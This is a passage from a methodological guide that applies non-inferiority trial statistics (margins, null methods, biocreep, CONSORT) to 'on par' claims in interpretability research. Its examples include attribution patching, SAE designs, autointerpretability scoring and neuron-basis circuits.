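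Gladstone and Vach's less reassuring figure, that 56% of the treatments passing a typical trial were worse, assumed that 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse. When they assumed that only half were, which they accept may be more realistic, an average of 36% of those that passed were worse. The margins would therefore give weak protection against a run of worse treatments, but such runs don't seem to be the norm.

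Gladstone and Vach propose adding a third limit on the margin, M3, to M1 and M2. It is narrow enough that fewer than half of the treatments that pass will be worse than the standard, even if 69% of those tested are worse. For continuous outcomes in a trial with 90% power, M3 is 0.2 standard deviations, about half the margin trials typically used.

An average over all trials can also hide a decline in one type. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2018), in *Do non-inferiority trials of reduced intensity therapies show reduced effects?*, looked separately at trials that compared a treatment with a weaker version of itself, such as a lower dose or a shorter course. They took 182 comparisons from five leading medical journals.

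| | Weaker version of the same treatment | Other new treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 36 | 146 |
| Non-inferior or superior | 58.3% | 82.2% |
| Superior | 2.8% | 18.5% |
| Estimate favoured the reference | 77.8% | 39.7% |
| Average change in risk | 2.5 points higher | 0.7 points lower |

The weaker versions failed more often, but well over half still passed, even though the estimates mostly pointed towards a loss. Aberegg and colleagues see this as a sign of biocreep, but it doesn't show that any of these treatments became the reference for a further cut.

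Many "on par" claims in interpretability are about weaker versions of an existing method. The SAE in the opening table, for example, is a standard SAE trained on a tenth of the data. For these claims, the reduced-intensity trials are a better guide than the overall average.

None of these averages tracks a chain of comparisons from one reference to the next. Komorowski, Bai and colleagues came closer in *Secondary Analysis of a Systematic Review*, which examined 32 non-inferiority trials of antifungal drugs. They looked for results that increasingly favoured the older drug and for references that became less effective from trial to trial. Both patterns seemed uncommon, but the sample was small and many of the trials were at risk of bias.

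### Activation patching and its cheaper approximations

The clearest chain in interpretability starts with activation patching, in which researchers copy activations between runs. Testing 10,000 components on 1,000 prompts this way takes about 10 million runs, so researchers have developed a series of approximations that need less compute.

Let *a* be a component's activation, *δ* the change that patching makes to it, and *f* a measure of the model's output, such as the probability of the correct answer.

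- **Activation patching** measures the exact effect, f(a + δ) − f(a).
- **Attribution patching** estimates this effect by multiplying δ by the slope of f at a.

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate every component's effect on the output for a pair of prompts. Its weakness is that it assumes the output changes linearly with the activations.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used this estimate to find circuits and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). They compared it with ACDC, an automated method based on activation patching, by measuring how well each recovered circuits that people had already found for three tasks. EAP did best on two tasks and a version of ACDC did best on the third. Despite the paper's title, part of its argument is that EAP is "competitive with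 ACDC" and needs far less compute. The paper sets no margin for how much worse EAP could be and still count as competitive.

Syed and colleagues also compared the estimates with activation patching, but only on a small model that completes code documentation, because exact patching of GPT-2 Small required too much compute. The estimated effects explained 27% of the variance in the exact ones and were about twice as large. EAP recovered the known circuits well even though it did not approximate activation patching accurately.

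The next step was EAP-IG, which uses slopes from several points between the two activations instead of one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced it, evaluates a circuit mainly by its faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour. In an appendix comparison with activation patching, EAP-IG's errors were slightly smaller than EAP's, but its ranking of the connections agreed significantly less well with the exact ranking.

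A later paper, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), describes EAP-IG as "a more accurate approximation to activation patching". Its average error was lower, but these methods build a circuit from the top-ranked connections, and the ranking had become worse. A reader who saw only the later paper would have no reason to suspect that the ranking was worse.

Other researchers made activation patching their main standard again. *AtP* (2024) found two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Slopes are a poor guide when a model's attention is already close to its maximum, and large positive and negative effects can cancel out. The paper introduces a fix for each. *RelP* (2025) replaces the slopes with coefficients from another attribution method to agree better with activation patching.

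Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error in models from five families, with up to 9 billion parameters. Most of it comes from the curvature of the network after the patched component. They therefore add a second term to the estimate:

slope × δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is a matrix that describes this curvature. With the extra term, the estimate takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the curvature term by that of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

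Researchers have repeatedly checked methods in this chain against the original and found large errors but no steady decline in accuracy. The size of the error depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots. The method's estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects in one model and 0.089, which is no better than chance, in the other. A successful check on one model is therefore poor evidence that the method will be accurate on another.

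*Failure by Interference* (2025) went back to exact activation patching for its experiments because EAP and similar shortcuts did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. To reduce the computation, it searched only among attention heads and left the model's other layers in the circuit.

Poor agreement with activation patching doesn't always make a method worse for its purpose. Someone who wants a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour may prefer EAP-IG despite its ranking. Activation patching is also an imperfect standard, because its results depend on the choice of altered prompt, components and output measure. But a paper that changes the standard should say so. Otherwise, a gain on the new standard may hide a loss on the old one.

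### From human judges to cheap automated scores

A second chain concerns methods for scoring feature descriptions. People can judge whether a description fits the texts that activate a feature, but this is slow. In simulation scoring, a language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

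Two later scores, detection and fuzzing, need less computation. In detection, a model predicts which whole texts will activate the feature, much as in SAEBench's automated interpretation test. In fuzzing, the model judges particular tokens within a text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) explains that detection needs less computation than simulation because the model makes only one yes-or-no decision per text.

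*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared simulation with several scores that take less compute, using 800 feature descriptions. Some agreed poorly with simulation. One based on text similarity had a correlation of only 0.28 with it. The scores also disagreed sharply on individual features. One description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The two scales are different, but 0.97 is close to the fuzzing maximum of 1, while 0.19 is not far above 0, the simulation score for useless predictions.

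*Group-SAE* (2024) used detection and fuzzing to compare SAEs, on the grounds that fuzzing "closely mirrors simulation scoring". This may hold on average, but the feature with scores of 0.97 and 0.19 shows that it can fail badly for a single description.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. The language models used as scorers achieved 0.838. A null method, a simple rule that does not use the description, would score 0.880 if the positions in the negative examples were random. A high fuzzing score on such data can therefore come from how the test was built, even if the description contributes nothing.

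*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* states in its subtitle that "Pipeline Choices Dominate Autointerpretability Score Variance". If so, scores from two papers with different pipelines can't be combined in a series of comparisons.

These comparisons go back only as far as simulation, so they can't show whether the cheap scores still agree with human judgement. That also depends on how well simulation agrees with people. To check the whole chain, researchers could have people, simulation and the cheap methods all score the same descriptions. A few hundred descriptions would be enough for a useful estimate, although the human judgements would make this much more expensive than an automated test.

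### Successive SAE designs

SAE designs have changed quickly, from the original type, which uses a simple cut-off called ReLU, to Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. There is too little evidence to say whether quality has drifted. To find out, someone would have to check which older designs each paper retrained, how well it tuned them and which scores it used.

SAEBench offers some protection because Karvonen and colleagues scored many SAEs with the same tests, so designs can be compared directly rather than through a chain of successive comparisons. But a shared benchmark can reveal drift only in what it measures, and Chanin's audit found that several of SAEBench's tests are too noisy to separate similar SAEs or can't detect scrambled directions.

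Researchers could check for accumulated losses directly by training the original and newest designs on the same activations, with equal tuning, and scoring both alongside a null method. If the newest design scored higher than the original on tests that can detect a useless SAE, there would be little reason to worry about the steps in between.

### Do enough papers claim parity for this to matter?

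The best argument against worrying about biocreep in interpretability is that most papers claim to improve on earlier methods, not to match them. If each new reference method really is better than the last, quality rises. Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulation supports this. The approved drugs improved over time when the new drugs varied widely enough in quality that some were far better than the first.

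Old interpretability methods also remain available. Researchers can still download an old SAE or run activation patching, whereas a hospital may stop using a drug once a new one becomes standard. Researchers have also gone back to activation patching and found errors in attribution patching, which approximates it.

These points make a long, unnoticed decline less likely, but a claim of improvement doesn't rule one out. EAP's claim to outperform earlier methods rested partly on parity, and EAP-IG improved on one measure while its ranking became worse. A claimed improvement can also be due to luck, especially if the researchers tried many variants and reported the best. We can't assume that the share of parity claims is small without counting them, and the count should include papers that claim their method is better overall but only equal in quality.

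The risk is probably highest when each new method is meant to save money, such as by training SAEs on less and less data or scoring descriptions with cheaper models. Each method is then a reduced version of the last, so a small loss is expected at each step.

### Preventing drift

The most direct remedy is to keep the first well-tested reference in every comparison. If that reference scored 0.72 and the margin is 0.015, each later test must show that the new method's true score is less than 0.015 below the reference's, however many methods came in between. The total loss then can't exceed one margin, apart from the usual 2.5% risk of error in each test. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in *A victim of its own progress* for new migraine drugs, where they consider biocreep a real risk. They want margins to be based at least partly on the reference drug's own placebo-controlled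 trials.

If the original SAE is still available, this adds only eight evaluation runs of 20 to 40 minutes each, or about three to five hours in total. If the claim is about training methods, or the comparison moves to a new language model, the researchers also have to retrain the reference with several seeds, which takes around 12 GPU-hours per SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' set-up.

Exact activation patching of every component often takes too much compute, but patching a random sample can be enough. *AtP* uses such a sample to put an upper bound on the size of the effects that attribution patching may have missed. If researchers patch 300 randomly chosen components that attribution patching dismissed and find no large effects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissed components have one. If 10,000 components were dismissed, almost 100 could still have large effects,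 so a stronger guarantee needs a larger sample.

Researchers can also use exact measurements to improve estimates that take less compute. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether errors measured on a few components can correct the estimates for the rest. It counts the compute needed to make and check the correction, as a fair comparison must. According to the paper, accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because testing a circuit involves changing many components at once.

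Rerunning the null method guards against a different problem, which is that the advantage may have shrunk or may never have been as large as the first paper reported. It also removes the accumulated uncertainty. In the example with four successive methods, the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.038. Comparing the fourth method directly with the null method would narrow it to 0.009 to 0.027, if the estimate stayed at 0.018. This takes eight runs of the null method. The chain of five comparisons would need 40 runs per method in each comparison to be equally precise.

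Keeping only the first reference sets too low a standard once the field improves. If the best SAE scores 0.75, a new one at 0.72 would match the original but be a poor choice today. Researchers should therefore also compare the new method with the best one so far, as Odem-Davis and Fleming recommend, although this makes the test harder to pass over time. As with any reference, they should rerun the best method with fresh seeds. If that method is too expensive for most users, researchers can report how far the new method falls short of it without requiring a pass.

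When a direct comparison is impossible, for example because the original code or model is no longer available, researchers have to carry the uncertainty forward with the formula above. The calculation takes almost no extra work, but the wider interval may mean they can't claim non-inferiority. They should also allow for changes between the comparisons, which the formula leaves out.

Sometimes researchers can avoid a chain of comparisons by planning the steps together. Quartagno, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, describe a trial for shortening a course of treatment. The investigators assign patients to seven lengths between 8 and 20 days, instead of testing 18 days against 20, then 16 against 18. They fit a curve to the cure rates and look for the shortest course whose cure rate stays within the margin of the 20-day rate. In simulations with 500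 patients, resampling gave good error control in most cases but not all.

The same design would suit claims about training SAEs on less data. Researchers could train seven SAEs, halving the number of tokens each time from 500 million to about 8 million. If training time is proportional to the number of tokens, training all seven would take only about twice as long as training the first alone, or roughly 24 GPU-hours per seed. Every SAE would be compared with the same reference, using the same margin.

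## Judging published "on par" claims

Readers can seldom rerun a published comparison, but they can put six questions to it:

1. Which reference method did the researchers use, and was it a strong one?
2. Did they include a null method, or anything that could serve as one?
3. What was the margin, and why?
4. Which sources of noise did they measure?
5. How many comparisons did they make?
6. What do they, or later researchers, use the claim to support?

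For several recent papers, the answers support a narrower claim than the published one. In other cases, the authors never claimed parity at all.

### An equivalence test on reconstruction

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun et al., 2025) includes a formal equivalence test, which is rare in interpretability. Its method extends an SAE with two kinds of relation between features. A time-delayed relation links a feature on one token to a feature on a later token. In US court documents, for example, a feature for "appeals" tends to come before one for "affirmed". An instantaneous relation links features that are active on the same token.

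SAEBench doesn't measure such relations, so the researchers expected their model only to "perform on par with established SAEs" on it. They write that these results confirmed the expectation:

| SAE | Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | Probing, one feature | Absorption (lower is better) | Automated interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0110 | 0.6555 | 0.0141 | 0.6791 |
| TopK | 0.0097 | 0.7141 | 0.0280 | 0.6822 |
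| New method | 0.0108 | 0.6736 | 0.0139 | 0.6883 |

(Absorption is a fault in which a general feature stays silent because a more specific one has taken over, as when a feature for animals doesn't fire on "dog".)

The equivalence test covers only the reconstruction loss. Song and colleagues took 100 samples per method and set a margin of 0.001 in either direction. They report that the 90% interval for every pair of methods lay inside the margin and conclude that all three are equivalent.

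The paper gives no reason for choosing a margin of 0.001, which is about 9% of the ReLU SAE's loss. There is no null method, so M1 is unknown. Two badly chosen settings in the paper's tuning experiments raised the loss to 0.11 and 0.90, so the margin is at least small compared with the effect of outright failure. But nobody has shown how much a change of 0.001 matters to someone interpreting the features.

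The paper doesn't define "sample" either. It mentions one main training seed and two extra ones, so the samples are probably batches of test data, not 100 separately trained SAEs. In that case, the test compares three particular SAEs and doesn't account for training noise.

The test result also conflicts with the table. If a 90% interval lies within 0.001 of zero, the observed difference must too. But in the table, the TopK SAE's loss differs from the new method's by 0.0011 and the ReLU SAE's differs by 0.0013, and both gaps exceed 0.001 even allowing for rounding. The 100 samples must have given different averages from those in the table, and the paper includes no explanation for this.

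Song and colleagues add that their samples gave them 80% power to detect a difference of 0.00127. By a rough calculation, each 90% interval would extend about 0.00075 on either side of the estimate, so only observed differences below about 0.00025 could pass. In the table, only the new method and the ReLU SAE are that close.

It is also unclear where the new method's four scores come from. Identical scores appear in an appendix table, whose caption describes a simplified model without time-delayed relations, trained on Gemma-2-2B. According to the main text, the researchers used Pythia-160M. If the caption is right and the other two SAEs were trained on Pythia, the comparison mixes two language models and can't show anything about the methods.

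Even a perfect equivalence test on reconstruction would not show that the features are equally interpretable. In the artificial-data experiment described earlier, SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction recovered very different shares of the true features. In Song and colleagues' table, the TopK SAE has the best reconstruction and the worst absorption.

The other columns are more relevant. If all the scores do come from one language model, and if Chanin's noise figures carry over to it, they give these 95% intervals for the loss from using the new method:

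| Score | Against ReLU | Against TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature | −0.053 to 0.017 | 0.006 to 0.076 |
| Automated interpretation | −0.025 to 0.007 | −0.022 to 0.010 |

With a margin of 0.02, the new method would pass on automated interpretation against both SAEs. On probing, it would pass against the ReLU SAE but not the TopK SAE, where it is worse by more than evaluation noise explains. "On par with established SAEs" reads as a claim about all eight comparisons, which cover four scores for each of the two reference SAEs.

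The claim supports the paper's main argument that users can learn how features relate without giving up the quality of an ordinary SAE. The evidence for the relations is separate. On legal text, the new method scored 19.95 on "relation recovery", compared with 0.54 for a regression fitted to ordinary SAE features. This score is one coefficient divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients, so it probably favours the new method, which is trained with a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero. A regression with the same penalty would be a fairer comparison.

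If we set aside the doubt about the language model, the paper supports this sentence: "The new SAE scored at most about 0.01 below either standard SAE on automated interpretation, but about 0.04 below the TopK SAE on one-feature probing."

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers began to train SAEs largely because they thought a model's individual neurons were uninterpretable. A neuron here is a hidden unit in one of the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. If neurons work as well as SAE features, researchers can skip training SAEs.

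*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct parity claim, that neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". This means that a circuit made of neurons can reproduce a behaviour with about as few components as a circuit made of SAE features.

Their main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, the researchers did the following:

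1. They estimated every unit's effect on the choice of verb, using 300 pairs of sentences.
2. They kept the units with the largest effects as the circuit and set all the others to their average activation.
3. On 40 new pairs, they measured how much of the full model's preference for the correct verb survived. This is the circuit's faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every unit set to its average.
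4. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, to check that little of the preference was left.

The reference was a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope. The set-up favors Llama Scope in one respect, because an SAE circuit may include a single unit for the SAE's reconstruction error, which is everything the SAE failed to capture. The researchers also report supporting results on two Gemma 2 models with other public SAEs.

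The paper doesn't designate a null method, but one of its comparisons can serve as one. Earlier studies had represented neurons by the MLP block's outputs, which are mixtures of all its neurons. Circuits built from these outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from the neurons themselves, so the test can detect a poor choice of units.

Arora and colleagues state no margin for "as sparse". Requiring a new method to keep half of the reference's advantage would be a bad rule here. SAE features beat the MLP outputs by a factor of at least 100, and half of that on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 10. Few people would call a circuit with ten times as many units "as sparse". Someone who has to inspect every unit by hand might accept a factor of 1.5 or 2.

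The 40 test pairs per sentence type also limit the precision. If the difference in faithfulness between a neuron circuit and an SAE circuit had a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs (an invented figure), the 95% interval would be ±0.06 for one sentence type and ±0.03 for all four together. Sentences built from the same template are unlikely to be independent, so the real intervals would be wider. The circuits could also change if a different 300 pairs were used to find them, as circuits did in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

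The result depends on how the researchers estimate each unit's effect. With integrated gradients, a common method, neurons were "somewhat less sparse than SAE features". The gap closed only with RelP, one of the approximations to activation patching discussed earlier. RelP clearly helped the neurons, slightly helped the SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and did not help the SAEs trained on the running sum of the layers' outputs.

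The gap disappeared when the researchers switched from integrated gradients to RelP, which could look as if they chose RelP for that result, but they had independent reasons to switch. RelP needs one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients needs ten, and it was the best attribution method they tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a separate set of tests. Still, the "on par" claim should name RelP, because the integrated gradients results are evidence against parity.

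The evidence supports this claim: "On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen with RelP reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and we saw no remaining advantage for SAE features." This is a substantial result, though it doesn't establish non-inferiority.

Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama computes the capital of a given city's state. They found small groups of neurons for single steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. This result doesn't depend on parity with SAE features, because neurons that let a researcher control an answer are useful even if SAE features would have done slightly better.

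### Claims that neurons are readable

A sparse circuit helps little if nobody can work out what its neurons do. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood. Each neuron has two "neuron poles" because its positive and negative activations can mean different things. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

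This estimate describes only neurons. It would be correct whether SAE features scored 80% or 99% in the same audit. Citing it as evidence that neurons are "on par with SAEs" treats it as a comparison with SAE features, which it does not include.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact number, which depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats. If only strong activations count, the share of neurons without an arbitrary mixture of jobs is closer to 97%, though the samples were small.

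The essay also mentions a 2023 project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

To support a parity claim, the same judges would need to rate neurons, SAE features and random directions from the same layer without knowing which was which, with the random directions as the null method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of test, which compares findings with explicit alternative hypotheses.

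In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Comparing this figure with the 0.84 that a public SAE scored on automated interpretation in Chanin's audit does not show that neurons are easier to describe, because the two figures come from different language models, texts and judges. Random text is also an easy contrast. For a neuron that fires on "Colorado", the vague description "US states" might score almost as well as the correct one.

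Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each forward pass and found that the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. In a later LessWrong post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took 2.9% as the largest permitted rise and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but stayed well above the 7.8% kept in Goodfire's model. The number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

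Using the same limit for every model is a sensible way to compare them, but the 2.9% came from one experiment, and nobody had argued beforehand that users could accept such a loss. A model that stays within the limit has matched Goodfire's result, but the missing neurons may still have mattered. Margins can easily start this way, when researchers take the loss observed in one paper as the tolerance for the next.

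Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic make no "on par" claim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They focus on what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas many earlier critics looked at what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires on unrelated texts, some about the password cracker John the Ripper and others about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both.

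Shone and Dunlap say openly that they changed the measure. To compare their 1% with a figure for SAEs, someone would have to apply the same measure to SAE features.

### Steering and detection with neurons

The second part of the Anthropic work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), does claim that neurons steer a model "about as well as trained methods". Neurons have the advantage of needing no further training or labelled examples. An AI agent or a simple similarity search picks suitable ones based on their descriptions, the texts that activate them and what they add to the output.

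"Trained methods" is very broad. In *AxBench*, linear probes averaged only 0.098 on steering, while LoRA averaged 0.615, so matching a trained method could be impressive or mean little, depending on the method. The claim should therefore specify the method and how much worse neurons could be and still steer "about as well". Randomly chosen neurons, pushed equally hard, would be a good null method because comparing against them would show whether the selection matters.

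The statement about detecting harmful text is better worded. Neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This places neurons between a weak reference and a strong one, so a practitioner knows to train a classifier if labels are available and to consider neurons if they aren't.

Shone and Dunlap then use neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The steering result only weakly supports this use, because steering a model and finding its hidden behaviours are different tasks. A comparison of how many hidden behaviours the auditor finds with neurons and with a rival method would be much better evidence.

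### Automated feature descriptions

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to describe SAE features. For each feature, the model writes several descriptions, and another model writes texts to fit each one. Descriptions whose texts strongly activate the feature become good examples for further training, and plausible descriptions that fail this test become bad examples.

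The references are strong and include Neuronpedia descriptions written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He et al. say their method improves on the baselines "across most metrics", which is a superiority claim. They also call its performance "highly competitive", which readers may take to mean "no worse anywhere".

"Most" is accurate. The researchers tested two layers in each of three language models on six metrics, which makes 36 comparisons. SAEExplainer had the best score in 31, tied for best in one and lost four. Two of the losses are on percentage scores:

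| Model and score | SAEExplainer | Best reference | Loss | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, second layer, Input | 84.33 | 86.33 | 2.00 | −3.7 to 7.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, second layer, Output | 38.33 | 40.00 | 1.67 | −6.1 to 9.5 |

The Input score measures how well a description captures the texts that activate a feature, and the Output score measures how well it captures the feature's effect on what the model writes. The intervals assume 300 features per score, because the percentages are multiples of a third of a point, as they would be with 300 features. They also treat the methods as if each had been tested on separate features. A paired analysis on the same features would probably give narrower intervals.

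With a margin of 5 points, neither result would show that SAEExplainer is worse or that it is no worse. Some of its wins are just as uncertain. On one Llama layer, SAEExplainer leads GPT-5 by 77.67 to 77.33 on the Input score, a difference of one feature in 300.

All five methods had Output scores between 33% and 40% on that Gemma-2-27B layer, compared with 57% to 77% on the other layers. Without scores for a null method, such as one that swaps descriptions between features, readers can't tell whether any of the five worked there.

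The six metrics also deserve different weight. One is the difference between two others, and another checks whether texts written from a description activate the feature, which is almost exactly what the training rewarded. The Input and Output scores are more independent evidence, and SAEExplainer led on 10 of the 12 comparisons on those scores. This is good evidence that its descriptions usually scored higher than those by GPT-5 and Claude, but not that they are no worse on every layer and metric. The comparison should also account for the training SAEExplainer requires, because He and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each language model.

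### Not shown and shown to be false

A claim of "no worse" is shown true if the whole interval for the loss lies below the margin, and shown false if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval contains the margin, the claim is unresolved. The verdict can therefore depend on the margin. When Song and colleagues' method is compared with the TopK SAE on probing, the interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.076. The claim would be shown false with a margin of 0.005, unresolved with 0.04, and shown true with 0.08. But a margin of 0.08 is about as large as the whole advantage of a trained SAE over one with a frozen encoder in the earlier example.

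Some of the claims in the table are ones that nobody made but that a reader could easily take from the papers.

| Possible claim | Does the source make it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The new SAE's reconstruction loss is within 0.001 of the TopK SAE's | Yes, Song and colleagues | Not shown, and the published averages conflict with it |
| The new SAE is on par with the TopK SAE on one-feature probing | Yes, Song and colleagues | Not shown, and the estimate favours TopK |
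| Neurons chosen with RelP are as sparse as SAE features | Yes, Arora and colleagues | Not shown, though the estimates support it for verb agreement |
| Neurons chosen with integrated gradients are as sparse as SAE features | No, Arora and colleagues report the opposite | Evidence against |
| Neurons are as readable as SAE features | No, neither Cammarata's estimate nor Shone and Dunlap's is a comparison | Not shown |
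| Neurons steer about as well as trained methods | Yes, Shone and Dunlap | Not shown without a named method and a margin |
| Neurons detect harmful text as well as trained classifiers | No, Shone and Dunlap report that they usually do less well | Evidence against |
| SAEExplainer's descriptions are no worse on any metric | Not directly, He and colleagues claim gains on most metrics | Not shown |

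None of these claims has been strictly shown to be false, because that would require a margin and an interval wholly above it. The two claims with evidence against them come closest, and in both cases the researchers reported the unfavourable result themselves.

Some open cases would be easy to settle. Arora and colleagues built their test sentences from templates, so researchers could generate many more. With 1,000 test pairs per sentence type instead of 40, the part of the interval that comes from the test sentences would be five times narrower, provided the new sentences varied enough to count as independent. Comparing the readability of neurons and SAE features would take more work, because someone would first have to design an audit that is fair to both.

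## Reporting the result

The papers in the previous section often lacked details that readers need to judge them, such as a margin, a null method or an explanation of the error bars. Medical journals have tried to prevent similar omissions with reporting checklists. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials.

### The CONSORT extension

The main CONSORT checklist is for trials that test whether one treatment is better than another. *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (2006) extended it to non-inferiority and equivalence trials. Piaggio, Elbourne and colleagues updated the extension in 2012 to match the 2010 version of CONSORT, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013). The table lists the items that matter most for non-inferiority,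 each with its counterpart for benchmarks.

| Part of the paper | What a trial report should state | Counterpart for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | That this is a non-inferiority trial | The same |
| Introduction | Why the trial has this design, the margin and the reason for it | The same |
| Participants | Whether they resemble those in the trials that established the reference treatment | Language model, layer and texts |
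| Treatments | Whether the reference treatment is the same as in those trials | Design and settings of the reference method |
| Outcomes | Which ones test non-inferiority and which superiority, and whether they match the earlier trials | Benchmark version and judge model |
| Sample size | Whether the calculation used the margin | Number of seeds and items |
| Early looks at the data | Which outcomes the stopping rules cover | The same |
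| Statistical methods | Whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided | The same |
| Analysis population | How many patients each analysis includes, and whether they stay in their assigned groups | Failed runs, silent features and filtered prompts |
| Results | Ideally, a figure of the interval against the margin | The same |
| Discussion | What the result means for the non-inferiority hypothesis, and a justification for any switch to superiority | The same |

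Readers can use the three comparisons with earlier trials to judge whether the constancy assumption holds. A benchmark paper can include a null method instead, so a checklist for interpretability should require one.

The 2025 update of the CONSORT checklist has 30 items and includes material from three other extensions, but not from the 2012 extension. That extension follows the numbering of the 2010 checklist, so authors who use it with the 2025 version have to match the items by topic.

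Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that authors follow it. Schiller and colleagues (2012) examined 209 reports of non-inferiority and equivalence trials. Nearly all defined a margin, but only about a quarter justified it. Fewer than half presented both an intention-to-treat and a per-protocol analysis, and about a fifth had a conclusion that was wrong or impossible to understand. The survey did not cover any of the three comparisons with earlier trials, so it doesn't show how often authors reported them.

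These problems were still common six years after the first extension. The survey came out in the same year as the update, so it can't show whether the update helped.

### What computing research already offers

Five sources already discussed in this reference contain rules or checklists that a benchmark paper could follow.

| Source | Margin | Null method | Noise | Many comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
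| Krishnamachari | Yes, fixed before the runs | Not required | 95% intervals, at least 10 seeds | Correct for them |
| Brom and Weigang | Yes, 2 points of accuracy | Not required for non-inferiority | Paired 95% intervals | State how many and label them exploratory |
| Asiaee | Not required | Not required | Intervals that allow early looks | Correct, or warn that the intervals are optimistic |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Not required | Three partly random SAEs | Several seeds "where feasible" | Read each metric separately |
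| Barez and colleagues | Not required | Random directions or components | Several seeds and settings | Report all five dimensions of quality |

None of them requires both a margin and a null method.

Krishnamachari gives the clearest recipe for a "same as baseline" claim, which is to check that the 95% interval for the difference falls within a margin declared in advance. In the worked example, a lightweight scheduler matches a heavier one on delay within a 2% margin (interval −1.1% to 1.4%) and uses 40% less compute (interval 36% to 44%). Reporting both intervals is good practice.

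For non-inferiority, the recipe checks that the whole interval lies above −M, which is correct for new minus old when higher scores are better. For delay, lower is better, so the researcher has to check the upper end of the interval instead. The tutorial's 15-item pre-submission checklist also omits the margin, so someone who used only that checklist could claim "same as baseline" without specifying one.

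Brom and Weigang define superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence, and add a fourth category, "no difference detected". Their margin of 2 percentage points is the smallest that a paired comparison on their 2,000 items could show. They acknowledge that it reflects the precision of the measurement rather than the consequences of an error, and they advise users for whom mistakes are serious to choose a smaller one. Even so, it is the kind of margin the EMA rejects in its draft, because it depends on what the study can achieve.

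One paper's most useful idea for others is a table that gives the status of 14 claims from its abstract. Two are confirmatory, meaning a preregistration fixed the test in advance. For seven more, the researchers wrote down the analysis before the runs but treat the results as exploratory. Three are fully exploratory, and two are simple measurements.

Under Asiaee's four-point checklist, the researcher states the inputs, interventions and score, reports a confidence sequence, describes any adaptive sampling, and deals with multiple comparisons. An experiment in the same paper shows why this isn't enough. Asiaee simplified the digit-recognition network by keeping a random 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped between images, the simplified network agreed with the original 95.4% of the time. After 249 tests, the method certified that they agreed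 at least 90% of the time. The certificate is statistically valid, but a reader would need to know that a randomly pruned network can also receive one.

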